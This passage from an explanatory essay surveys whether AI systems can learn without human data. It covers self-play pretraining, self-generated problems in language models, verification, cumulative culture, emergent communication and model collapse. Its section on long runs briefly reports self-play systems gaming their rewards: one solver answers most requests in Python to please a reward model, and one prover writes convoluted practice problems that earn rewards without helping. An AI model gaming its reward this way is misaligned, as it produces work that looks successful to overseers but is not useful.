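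Self-play can produce more programs, which increases *D*_u but not *D*_c. The term *B*/*D*_c^β therefore stays the same however long training continues, and adds to the error that computation can't remove. Suppose, with invented figures, that *E* is 1, the contingent term is 1.5 and the universal term is 2, and that the model is large enough for the term for its size to be negligible. The total error is then 4.5. If each tenfold increase in self-play removes a quarter of the universal term, the first lowers the error to 4.0 and the second to about 3.6, but further increases can't bring it below 2.5.

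Taken literally, the formula gives infinite error for a model trained on no natural data, because its *D*_c would seem to be zero. But the model gets some contingent information from the text it reads before each prediction. After a few hundred characters of English, it can tell which letters are common and perhaps recognise some short words. A model that could read more text at once would have a lower error floor, and the researchers note that one with an unlimited context might in theory learn any subject this way. It would then be getting its knowledge from human writing, even if it had never trained on any.

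They also use the formula to compare self-play with ordinary training. More natural data increases both *D*_c and *D*_u, and in the long run the total error falls at the rate of the term that shrinks more slowly. Self-play improves only *D*_u, but its exponents are broadly similar to those of ordinary training, so they cautiously suggest that learning universal structure may account for an important part of what ordinary models gain from more data.

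This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. It relies on imprecise exponents and on the assumption that both kinds of information grow as a power of the amount of data. The published exponents for DNA, between 0.01 and 0.06, are also far below the 0.435 for self-play. Part of that difference may arise because the self-play learner has to learn which eight symbols DNA uses, whereas a model trained on DNA learns this almost immediately.

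A more direct test is to train a model on natural data after self-play and see how much less data it needs. Cowsik and colleagues did this with their 24.4-million-parameter model. To finish learning, it needed 320 million tokens of sound recordings instead of the 496 million needed from a blank start, and 421 million tokens of photographs instead of 588 million. It also learned faster from text. By the end of training, however, its lead in accuracy had narrowed considerably, so the main benefit was speed. These comparisons exclude the 34 billion self-made tokens used in self-play, which is almost 200 times the number of tokens saved on sound, although one self-play model can be reused for many kinds of data.

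### Random programs and formal languages

The idea of learning from arbitrary programs comes from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of inference that favours short programs. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to approximate it by training neural networks on the output of random programs, written in a language similar to the one Cowsik's generator uses. They showed that a network trained this way would approach the ideal method given unlimited data, time and capacity. In practice, their networks became somewhat better at 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. They did not test the networks on human text.

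Grau-Moya and colleagues also recognized that random programs might be a slow way to prepare for human tasks, because the chance that a random program would print something like the works of Shakespeare is negligible. They proved that the guarantee still holds when some programs are more likely to be chosen than others, provided that every program has some chance of being chosen and a few technical conditions are met. They suggested learning which programs to favour, and self-play is one way to do that.

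Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, showed that a model could get better at predicting human text without training on any. He passed random characters through neural networks with random parameters, fed some of the results through further random networks, and trained a model on about 20 million of the resulting sequences. The model predicted Wikipedia articles, a German book and program code better than a method that counts which characters have followed which in the passage so far, and larger models did better still.

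But Bloem's model failed at some very simple tasks. In one, a group of six random binary digits is followed by the same digits in reverse, a pattern that a truly universal predictor would soon learn. Bloem acknowledges that "universal" slightly overstates what his method achieved. His results are still the closest thing to independent support for the zero-data approach, because nobody seems to have published a replication of the self-play experiment by early October 2026. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), a theoretical paper from that month, examines how far predictors learned from limited data fall short of the ideal, but it builds on the work of Grau-Moya and colleagues and doesn't repeat the experiment.

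Other researchers use artificial data as a short warm-up before ordinary pretraining. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained models on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. The most useful language consisted of many kinds of brackets. Every open bracket must be closed, but the pairs may cross, as in "( [ ) ]". After this warm-up, a billion-parameter model needed 33 per cent fewer tokens to reach the same error on English as a model without it.

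In smaller models, a warm-up on brackets also helped more than one on human text. The researchers found that parts of the network that had learned to match brackets remained important when it later processed grammar. A warm-up on random strings made the models worse, so the benefit did not come from just any prior training. Too much training on brackets was also harmful.

Later experiments suggest that a small amount of artificial data can replace a fairly large amount of human text. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that when such data made up 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of training, models could reach the same error with 55 per cent of the usual English text, 67 per cent of the code or 86 per cent of the mathematics. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), Lee, Han and colleagues first trained models on 164 million tokens from cellular automata whose rules are neural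 networks. This improved the prediction of text by up to 6 per cent and worked better than first training on 1.6 billion tokens of human text. Their models had 400 million to 3 billion parameters, so the benefit isn't limited to models as small as Cowsik's. However, all these models later trained on human text, which supplied the vocabulary and facts that the artificial data lacked.

The choice of artificial data can matter in ways that are hard to predict. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) trained small models to track a stack, a list where the last item added is the first removed, before pretraining. This used about 1 per cent of the training tokens. The models later scored higher on questions that require a chain of facts, by up to 3.9 points out of 100 on one test, but were no better at predicting text. Training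 with a queue, where the first item added is the first removed, did not help, and neither did training with a stack after pretraining.

These results pose a problem for a formula that treats universal structure as a single quantity, *D*_u. A stack and a queue differ by one simple rule and led to almost the same error on text, but only the stack improved the models' answers. A generator may therefore produce more and more structure without producing the kind that a particular ability requires, and the error on text might not show this.

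## Can language models improve by setting their own problems?

In Cowsik and colleagues' experiment, one blank network wrote programs for another to learn from. Several research groups have tried a similar arrangement with pretrained language models. The model both writes and solves the problems, so its developers don't need a collection of human-written questions like the one used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These models get better at mathematics and programming, but the improvement often stops early.

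### How Absolute Zero works

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a single model to set problems and solve them. As the proposer, the model writes a short Python program and an input. A computer runs the program to find the output, and rejects the program if it crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives different results on two runs. As the solver, the model has to work out whichever of the program, input and output is missing.

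Suppose the program returns the second-largest number in a list. With the input [4, 9, 2], the output is 4. This can lead to three types of task:

- **Deduction:** The model sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- **Abduction:** The model sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that would produce it. The list [4, 5] is as good an answer as the original, because the computer checks only that the program returns 4.
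- **Induction:** The model sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes a program to match. The computer tests that program on further inputs.

The solver earns a reward for a right answer. The proposer's reward depends on *s*, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. It is zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails, and 1 − *s* otherwise. If the solver makes eight attempts, a task it solves six times earns the proposer 0.25, and one it solves once earns 0.875. The reward is therefore highest for tasks that the solver can only just manage, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. As the solver improves, familiar tasks earn less, so the proposer has to find harder ones.

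The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they note that the model could have started without it. After that, the proposer's prompts contained some of its earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different.

They compared the results with those of models that had practised on human-written problems. In the scores below, the coding score is the average over three tests, the mathematics score is the average over six, and the overall score is the mean of those two averages.

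| Model | Starting model | Human-written problems | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-7B | 8,500 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| CodeR1 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
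| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 8,500 | 45.5 | 44.3 | 44.9 |

The coding version of Absolute Zero had the best overall score, up from 40.2 before training, even though it practised only on puzzles about code and mathematics made up half of the score. But the models in the table didn't all start from the same base model. Among those that started from Qwen2.5-7B, Open-Reasoner-Zero did better than Absolute Zero, and the best scores in mathematics still came from models trained on human-written mathematics problems. These results suggest that self-written problems can replace thousands of human-written ones without much loss.

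The gains also depend heavily on the starting model. Absolute Zero added 5.7 points to a coding model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 to one with 7 billion and 13.2 to one with 14 billion. On tests similar to the training tasks, the smallest seemed to level off after about 200 training steps, while the other two kept improving. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model, gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from practice on human-written problems.

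Most of the improvement came from practising on problems that the pretrained model could already write, rather than from learning to write better ones. Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.8 before this training and 46.8 after Zhao and colleagues trained it to both write and solve problems. When they trained it only to solve them, it still scored 45.4.

### What can replace the program run?

Running a program is a reliable check, but most questions aren't about programs. R-Zero replaces the check with a majority vote. One copy of a model writes questions and another answers each of them several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. The question-writer's reward is

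1 − 2|*s* − ½|

where *s* is now the share of answers that agree with the majority. It is highest when half of them agree, and there is a penalty for repetitive questions. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, ran R-Zero on Qwen3-8B-Base. Its average score on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 49.9 to 53.7.

Training a model on the majority vote among its own answers can make it more confident without making it right. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, and the model picks the right one 60 per cent of the time. The majority of nine attempts will be right about 73 per cent of the time, so training on the vote helps. If the model is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about 27 per cent of the time, and training will usually reinforce the mistake. R-Zero's reward makes this worse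 because it favours questions that split the model's answers, where a vote is least reliable.

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write requests that would lead to low-scoring answers and then try to answer them well, with a reward model scoring the answers. The trained model won 40.6 per cent of comparisons with the original. Compared with itself, the original would win a third, lose a third and tie a third. Ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of requests gave almost the same result, 40.9 per cent. A later conference version of the paper also reports improvements in mathematics and coding. The method doesn't need human-written requests, but it still depends on human preferences through the reward model.

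*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has a model write whole practice environments, including the code that decides whether an attempt succeeds, and a hint for each one. The designer's reward is the difference between the solver's scores with and without the hint. If the solver scores 0.8 with the hint and 0.3 without it, the reward is 0.5. The reward is zero for an impossible environment, where both scores are 0, or a trivial one, where both are 1. With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE scored 5.3 points higher on average across eight tests than the best method with a fixed set of environments. Its environments were also still changing almost 400 steps into training. However, the designer works from documents in a large pretraining corpus, which Liu and colleagues found critical to its success, so SPADE continues to draw on human text during self-play.

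*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works without a verifier. It trains one model to write questions with hints, and another to answer them. The second model answers a question without the hint, and the program then calculates how likely it would have been to give the same answer with the hint. The question-writer's reward is the average amount by which the hint lowers each token's log probability. If the hint lowers a typical token's probability from 0.5 to 0.2, for example, the reward is log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. The answering model then learns to prefer the answers it gives with hints to those it gives without them.

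In experiments with Qwen and Llama models, this raised scores by up to 3.74 points on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and 5.21 points on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. But a misleading hint can change an answer as much as a helpful one. Huang and colleagues prove that their method works under certain conditions. One condition is that the hinted answers are usually better, which a verifier would have to establish.

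| System | How it judges answers | Starting model | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Runs a program | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 to 50.4 in coding and mathematics |
| R-Zero | Takes a majority vote | Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.9 to 53.7 on nine reasoning tests |
| Language Self-Play | Asks a reward model | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Wins 40.6% of comparisons, against an expected 33.3% |
| SPADE | Runs code written for each environment | Pretrained models of up to 30 billion parameters | 5.3 points more than the best fixed set of environments |
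| G-Zero | Measures the effect of a hint | Qwen and Llama models | Up to 5.21 points on AIME 2025 |

The tests differ too much to rank the systems by these gains. Yu and colleagues' direct comparison lists Absolute Zero at 52.8 with Qwen3-8B-Base, slightly below R-Zero, but they took that figure from another group's report.

None of these checks can supply a fact that the model and its training materials lack. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving the model a search engine. The proposer receives an answer, such as a person's name, and searches for evidence from which to build a difficult question. The solver first has to find the answer in the documents that the proposer collected, which shows that the question is fair. It then has to answer the question by running its own searches. The model can learn new contingent facts this way, but mostly from pages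 that people wrote.

### Why do long runs go wrong?

Yu and colleagues report that models trained with methods such as Absolute Zero and R-Zero often soon stop improving and may even get worse, although in principle a model could go on setting itself harder problems forever. They say this happens because the model's mistakes and biases feed into its next set of training problems, so it drifts away from the truth, and because its problems become less varied as it keeps returning to familiar subjects.

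With one reward model, Kuba and colleagues' solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not they involved programming. The requests that the model generated also changed. After 500 rounds, it produced a question about Montessori classrooms, and after 1,000, a request for instructions to build a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a single scuba tank of air. Adding a score from the original model for the general quality of each exchange kept the training stable.

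Even a perfect verifier doesn't stop the problems a model sets itself from getting worse. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen et al., 2026) studied this in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a mathematical proof. The experiment started with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write such proofs, and a fixed set of 3,323 problems. For each problem the model had not solved, a second copy of it wrote an easier, related problem for practice.

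After about 4 million attempted proofs, the practice problems became long and convoluted. Over 80 per cent of them asked for a proof that at least one of several statements was true, compared with less than 10 per cent of the original problems. The conclusions to be proved grew to almost ten times the normal length. The solver could prove many of these practice problems, so they earned rewards, but they didn't help it with the original problems.

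Bailey and colleagues added a third copy of the model, called the Guide, to score each practice problem for relevance and simplicity. They estimate that the system would eventually solve 67.1 per cent of the original problems with the Guide and 65.5 per cent without it. This difference is small, not much larger than the 1.1-point uncertainty in their estimates. It mattered more that the second copy wrote each practice problem to help with a particular unsolved one. When it wrote problems without seeing an unsolved one and had no Guide, the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

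The solver's answers can also become less varied. With one common training method, the solver soon gave almost the same answer on every attempt at a problem, so it solved each practice problem either every time or never. The problem-writer then earned no rewards and stopped learning.

The full system eventually solved more of the problems than a model almost a hundred times larger did with four attempts at each. But the Guide's standards for judging problems came partly from people. The researchers read the practice problems during a long trial run and rewrote the Guide's instructions to address the flaws they found. They also trained the Guide to follow the required format, using 2,048 examples written by GPT-4.1 mini.

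*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) suggests why taste matters. It represents mathematics as a network in which related theorems are neighbours. If the network is well connected, a system that wanders from known theorems to their neighbours can exponentially increase the number it has proved. Those theorems may not be worth knowing, however, and Chen and Li propose a measure of diversity to steer the system away from artificially complicated ones.

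Yu and colleagues' system, R-Few, adds a little human data. It shows the question-writer up to five human-written examples at a time and also trains the solver on such examples. With 1 per cent of a collection of 232,000 questions from the web, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 55.1 on the nine reasoning tests, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero. With 5 per cent, about 11,600 questions, it scored 56.7. A model trained on the whole collection scored 56.0.

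The smaller Qwen3-4B-Base also scored higher with R-Few (50.7) than with R-Zero (48.2), but stayed well below the 54.3 it achieved with all the data. R-Few also selects questions of medium difficulty more carefully than R-Zero does, so the human examples may not account for all of the improvement. Still, these results suggest that a few thousand examples can keep a model's own questions from drifting.

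### What "zero data" leaves out

Absolute Zero, R-Zero, Language Self-Play, SPADE and G-Zero all start from models pretrained on human text. Such a model can already write Python, do algebra and recognise a sensible question before self-play begins. In the names and descriptions of these systems, "zero data" means no new training problems or answers. Absolute Zero therefore depends on people much more than its name suggests, and would not meet the standard of learning without human-supplied data.

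Minimo comes much closer to learning without human input. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) trained separate, randomly initialised networks on propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory, giving each only the axioms of its subject. Each network invented conjectures and tried to prove them with a tree search similar to AlphaGo Zero's.

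A random network would hardly ever write a meaningful mathematical statement, so Minimo lets its network choose only symbols that could continue a well-formed one. Most of its early conjectures were still false or too hard, and it proved only about 10 to 20 per cent of the first batch. But when it failed to prove a conjecture, it had often proved something else. For example, it might prove that 2 + 1 = 3 while trying to prove that 2 + 1 = 0. Minimo kept such results as training examples, both of proofs and of true statements. Without them, it ended up proposing only easy conjectures.

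Minimo trained for five rounds of 200 conjectures each. In group theory, the average proof of a new conjecture grew from 2.67 steps to 5, and the longest from 4 to 9. Minimo also got better at proving theorems from a logic textbook and from a game that teaches formal mathematics, though it had trained on neither. In arithmetic, only the final version could prove that adding 1 to *n* before adding *m* gives the same result as adding it afterwards.

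Minimo shows that the basic loop of setting and solving problems can work from scratch, but its mathematics was extremely simple. It couldn't reuse theorems it had proved, so it had to start every proof from the axioms, which can make proofs exponentially longer. Its conjectures also became harder mainly by becoming longer. In the last round of group theory, the conjecture with the longest proof was a cluttered statement about multiplying the identity element by itself. Bailey and colleagues' pretrained model also wrote needlessly complicated problems, so training on human text evidently doesn't prevent this.

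People still supplied Minimo's axioms, proof checker and rules for forming statements, but these contain very little mathematics compared with a library of textbooks. Nobody has run the method at close to the scale of a modern language model, so it is hard to say how much further it could go.

### Why checking can be easier than solving

Self-play can teach a model something because many answers are easier to check than to find. Checking a completed sudoku, for example, is much quicker than solving the puzzle.

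If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 500 independent attempts will include a right answer 99.3 per cent of the time. A verifier can pick out that answer even if it can't solve the problem itself, and training the model on the answer makes similar answers more likely.

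A model can sometimes act as its own verifier if it is better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. Bailey and colleagues point out that people often learn from problems they set themselves, despite checking their answers imperfectly. This is a reasonable argument against requiring a perfect verifier. But people also discover their mistakes from outside evidence, such as when a bridge sags or a colleague objects, and a model that relies only on its own judgment lacks this correction.

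How much easier it is to check an answer than to find one also varies by subject. The difference is large for factorisation and formal proofs, but may be small for a long argument in ordinary prose, where one subtle error can be as hard to spot as to avoid. There may be no difference for an isolated historical fact, because a model that doesn't know the date of a battle can't recognise the right date when it guesses it.

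### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already give, pretraining limits what self-play can achieve. Yue, Chen and colleagues argued for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models when *k* was small, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when *k* was large.

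An invented example shows how training can make a model more reliable but reduce the number of problems it can solve. Before training, the model solves problem A in 20 per cent of attempts and problem B in 1 per cent. Training raises its success on A to 90 per cent, but the model stops trying the approach that occasionally worked on B, so its success there falls to zero. Its average score rises from 10.5 to 45 per cent if it gets one attempt at each problem, but falls from almost 100 to 50 per cent if it gets 500 attempts and needs only one to succeed.

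One objection is that a model given many attempts could reach the right answer by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues partly answered this objection by reading the reasoning behind some of the successful attempts. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a program is unlikely to pass its tests by luck.

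*ProRL* (2025), by researchers at Nvidia, replied that most reinforcement learning stops too soon. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, logic puzzles and other problems. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak. Where the starting model was already good, training sometimes reduced the range of problems it could solve, as Yue and colleagues had found. The starting model had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, so even the new abilities built on human text.

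Results from 2026 suggest that suitable practice problems can help a language model solve a hard problem, but they don't settle whether models can improve by setting their own. Bailey and colleagues' self-play system eventually solved almost 10 per cent of 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning had never solved, despite about 1,200 attempts at each. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers chose problems on which the other method had scored zero and gave self-play twice as many attempts in total. However, as the solver got closer to solving a particular problem, it also solved more of the practice problems written for that problem.

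In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write simpler problems related to a single programming problem and practise on those before attempting the original. This raised the success rate by 35 percentage points, even with no way to check answers to the original problem. But the gains disappeared when the model had almost no chance of solving the problem before training.

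The two findings are compatible if self-play builds new abilities in small steps. A model may learn to solve a problem that was once far beyond it if it can solve the first practice problem and each one prepares it for the next. AlphaGo Zero must have learned this way, because its network started out random and had no hidden skill at Go. Pass@k can obscure this, because a random network gives every possible answer some tiny probability. With enough attempts it would solve every problem, but that would not mean it already had the ability. Pretraining on human text gives a model a much higher starting point, from which a useful first step is easy to find.

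### New mathematics from OpenAI

A model that starts from human text can still go beyond what humans know. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. The Next Web reports that they include a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of geometric objects and a result about the Riemann zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. Many come with proofs in Lean. OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors, and mathematicians have had little time to examine them.

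A Lean proof doesn't show that a result is new or important. But if even some of these results are both correct and new, the model has produced knowledge that no one had written down. This would be strong evidence against the idea that learning from people limits a machine to what people already know. However, mathematics is the most favourable subject for such a test because it needs no new evidence from the world.

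The release provides much less evidence about whether a machine could do this without people. Like OpenAI's earlier models, this one presumably learned first from human text, including a great deal of mathematics. Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function in 1859, and W. V. D. Hodge proposed his conjecture in the mid-twentieth century. People therefore supplied the questions, the definitions needed to state them, and many of the techniques for attacking them. A system that started as Minimo did would have had to develop complex numbers and modern geometry on its own, and then find some reason to pose the same questions.

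## Can machines build up knowledge by learning from one another?

A model that sets its own problems works largely alone, whereas people learn most of what they know from others and add a little to it. Nobody could have worked out how to smelt iron, predict eclipses and vaccinate children in a single lifetime. A large population of machines might learn from one another in this way and rediscover science, even if no single machine could.

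### How people accumulate knowledge

The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares human culture to a ratchet, which can turn forwards but can't slip back. One generation improves a tool, the next learns to make the improved version, and any further improvement starts from there. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that this process, known as cumulative culture, is the key to human success. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) explains that cumulative culture depends on both learning from others and discovering things independently. Learning from others saves each generation from having to start again, but a group that only copies never improves.

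A simple model shows why accurate copying matters. Suppose a group knows *K* things, and each generation forgets a fraction *f* of them and discovers *d* new ones. The next generation then knows

(1 − *f*)*K* + *d*

things. Growth stops when the group forgets as much as it discovers, which happens at *K* = *d*/*f*. With ten discoveries per generation and 10 per cent forgotten, the group can never build up more than 100 things. If it forgets only 1 per cent, the limit is 1,000. Real societies probably do better than this, because people who know more also have more ideas to combine.

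Human groups almost always inherit a language, but the deaf pupils who developed Nicaraguan Sign Language had almost none to inherit. Deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another before the 1970s. According to *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)*, a school opened in Managua in 1974 with 25 deaf pupils, and by 1983 it had 251. The teachers used only Spanish. The pupils communicated with one another through gestures and homesigns, the signs a deaf child invents to communicate with a hearing family. These developed into a new language that more than 1,500 deaf people now use every day.

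In *From Seed to System*, Kocab, Senghas and Pyers (2022) studied how the grammar of Nicaraguan Sign Language formed. They asked 34 deaf signers and 16 hearing people to put questions to a partner, and grouped the signers by when they had joined the signing community. Hearing people rarely furrowed their brows when asking a question. The earliest group of signers did so more often, and in the second and third groups it became a regular way of marking questions. The researchers conclude that each new group of children turned variable input into a more consistent grammar.

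The first pupils seem to have needed one another. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* compares them with homesigners who never joined a signing community. Neither group had an existing language to learn from, but the pupils had each other, whereas a homesigner's relatives use the signs only with that one person. As the title indicates, watching other people was not enough to teach the homesigners that people can hold false beliefs.

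This is good evidence that a group can create a language none of its members was taught, but much weaker evidence that a group of blank machines could do so. The children had human brains, and they took some of their gestures from the hearing people around them. They also created a way to express knowledge, which is different from making discoveries in a field like chemistry.

### How machines can share what they learn

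Machines can share knowledge by copying parameters directly. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, considers this a decisive advantage over people. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) explains that thousands of identical models can each train on different data and then average the parameter changes that each one computes, so every copy benefits from what the others have learned. People can't do this because no two brains are connected in the same way, so a pupil has to imitate what a teacher says and does, which is slow.

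Suppose two copies have a parameter set to 1.0. Training on its own data would lead the first copy to raise it by 0.4 and the second to lower it by 0.2. The average change is +0.1, so both copies set it to 1.1. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes Hinton as saying that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits in this way. If a 100-character English sentence compresses to about 300 bits, conveying as much would take more than three billion sentences. However, most of those trillion bits are probably not new knowledge, because sharing updates can't add to what the data contains.

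Averaging also doesn't make the group a better learner than a single machine with the same total computation. If the two copies average after every step, they make exactly the change that one copy would have made after studying both sets of data, only sooner. This speed is valuable when there is a lot to read, and Hinton gives it as the reason chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person. But GPT-4's copies read mostly human writing, so they were very quickly sharing knowledge that people had already discovered.

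*인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), an opinion piece in South Korea's OhmyNews, objects that Hinton gives a misleading picture of current systems. Public chatbots don't update their parameters as they talk to people, since nearly all their learning happens before release. This is a fair correction, although it describes how companies use these models now and not what the models could do. The article also objects that one copy's learning may raise a parameter that another's would lower. That is less of a problem, because training routinely resolves such conflicts by averaging, which works badly only if the copies' parameters have already diverged widely.

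Distillation, which DeepSeek used to merge its specialist models, doesn't need identical copies. The student learns more from the teacher's probabilities than from its answers alone. If a teacher labels a picture "cat" with a probability of 0.7, "lynx" with 0.25 and "lorry" with almost zero, the student also learns that cats look more like lynxes than like lorries. Models can teach each other in this way. In *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation*, which Hinton co-wrote, two networks trained on separate data and also learned to match each other's predictions. This let them fit very large datasets about twice as fast, even when adding more machines no longer helped the usual averaging method, which is Hinton's favourite channel.

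Machines can also exchange text. This is by far the slowest channel, but the receiver can check an argument or repeat an experiment before accepting the result, whereas a machine that copies another's parameters also copies its mistakes.

### Does a group find out more than one learner?

A group of machines usually outperforms one of its members simply because it uses more computation. A harder test compares the group with a single learner that uses the same total computation.

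Suppose a discovery has ten steps, and each attempt at a step has a 1 per cent chance of success. A learner that had to get all ten right in one go would need about 10²⁰ attempts. Recording each step as soon as it is found cuts the total to about 1,000, both for a single learner and for a group. The group finishes sooner because its members work at the same time, but to use less computation than the single learner, it needs some further advantage, such as members who explore in different ways.

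Cook and colleagues found one such advantage in small reinforcement-learning agents. In their simplest task, an agent works out a fixed sequence of digits by guessing, earning 1 point for each correct digit and losing 1 for each wrong one. In the second, it has to visit goals in the right order on a 7-by-7 grid while seeing only the 3-by-3 area in front of it. In the third, it has to find a short route between cities when some of their positions are hidden.

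Each new generation started with random parameters and trained alongside the best agent of the previous one. The new agents could always see that agent at first, then less and less often, until they had to act alone. They were rewarded only for doing the task well, not for imitating it. On the digit task, one round was enough to outperform an agent that had trained continuously for the length of five generations. The route-finding task took two rounds.

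The agents that trained continuously got stuck because they relied too heavily on what they had learned early on, a problem called primacy bias. Each new generation avoided this by starting fresh, and could still learn by watching its predecessor. Resetting part of a single agent's network gave some of the same benefit, but combining resets with generations worked best.

These groups had as much experience as the lone agent, counting a single line of descent. But they could use more computation in total, because each generation could contain several agents, and the researchers chose the best one as a model for the next generation. The experiment therefore doesn't quite pass the harder test.

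In a second version, the agents' parameters stayed fixed and only their memories changed. The agents first learned how to learn from others by training beside an "oracle", a program that could see information hidden from them. The researchers deliberately made the oracle err some of the time. Agents trained with a very accurate oracle relied on it too much and were later worse at building on earlier generations. Those trained with a very unreliable one never learned to benefit from watching others. With an oracle between these extremes, successive generations learned more of a new digit sequence than the oracles they had trained with, and did better than a single agent with the same total experience.

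Agents can also develop a language without any human text. Suppose one program can see whether food is on the left or the right, and a second program has to choose a side. The first can flash a red or a blue light to the second, and both earn a reward if the choice is correct. At first they act at random and are right half the time. If the first program happens to flash red when the food is on the left, and the second happens to choose left, the reward makes both more likely to do the same again, and red soon means "left". It could just as easily have meant "right". With ten situations and ten signals, there are 3,628,800 equally good codes, so groups that develop separately will probably settle on different ones, the same problem that the two runs of DORA had in Diplomacy.

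Such a code may not have anything like grammar. In a 2017 experiment by Satwik Kottur and colleagues, one program had to find out an object's colour, shape and style by questioning another. When the programs had plenty of symbols, they tended to use a different one for each object, which helped little with objects they hadn't seen. A language with reusable parts emerged only when the researchers restricted the vocabulary and the answering program's memory. Similarly, the Nicaraguan children's language became more regular as new learners took it up. Comparing the programs with a lone learner makes little sense, because a single program that could see the object wouldn't need to ask about it. The language lets programs pool what each of them knows, but they still have to obtain that knowledge first.

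Language models share a language because they learned it from people. In 2025, Samuel Schmidgall and Michael Moor gave groups of language-model agents an archive called AgentRxiv, where they could post research reports and read earlier ones. The agents looked for better ways to prompt a model to solve mathematics problems. One group that could build on its own earlier reports raised the model's score on a test by 11.4 per cent relative to its starting score, while several groups that shared an archive raised it by 13.7 per cent. Several groups use more computation than one, so the small additional gain doesn't show that they would have beaten a single group given the same amount of computation. The agents had also learned from human text how to do research.

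### How errors build up

When machines learn from one another's output, each can add mistakes of its own. If a fact has a 99 per cent chance of surviving each time one generation teaches the next, only about 37 per cent of facts will survive 100 generations. If each learner instead consults three teachers and accepts the majority view, the chance of an error at each step falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3,400, and about 97 per cent of facts will survive 100 generations. But this works only if the teachers make different mistakes, and copies of one model tend to make the same ones.

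Variety can disappear even if nobody makes a mistake in the ordinary sense. Take a bell curve with variance σ², which measures how widely its values are spread. A program draws 100 values from it and fits a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those values most probable. The next generation draws 100 values from the new curve, and so on. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the values from their own mean. Values are always slightly closer, on average, to their own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance tends to be too small. With *n* values, its expected size after *t* generations is

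σ²(1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ

With *n* = 100, the expected variance shrinks by 1 per cent each generation, and after 100 generations it is about 37 per cent of the original. In a typical run it is lower, around 13 per cent, because a few runs with high variance pull up the average. The centre of the curve also moves at random.

Rare values decline most. In the original curve, about one value in 370 is more than three standard deviations from the centre. If the variance has fallen to 37 per cent and the centre has not moved, only about one in 1.4 million is that far away. For a language model, the equivalent would be losing unusual words and little-known facts long before common ones.

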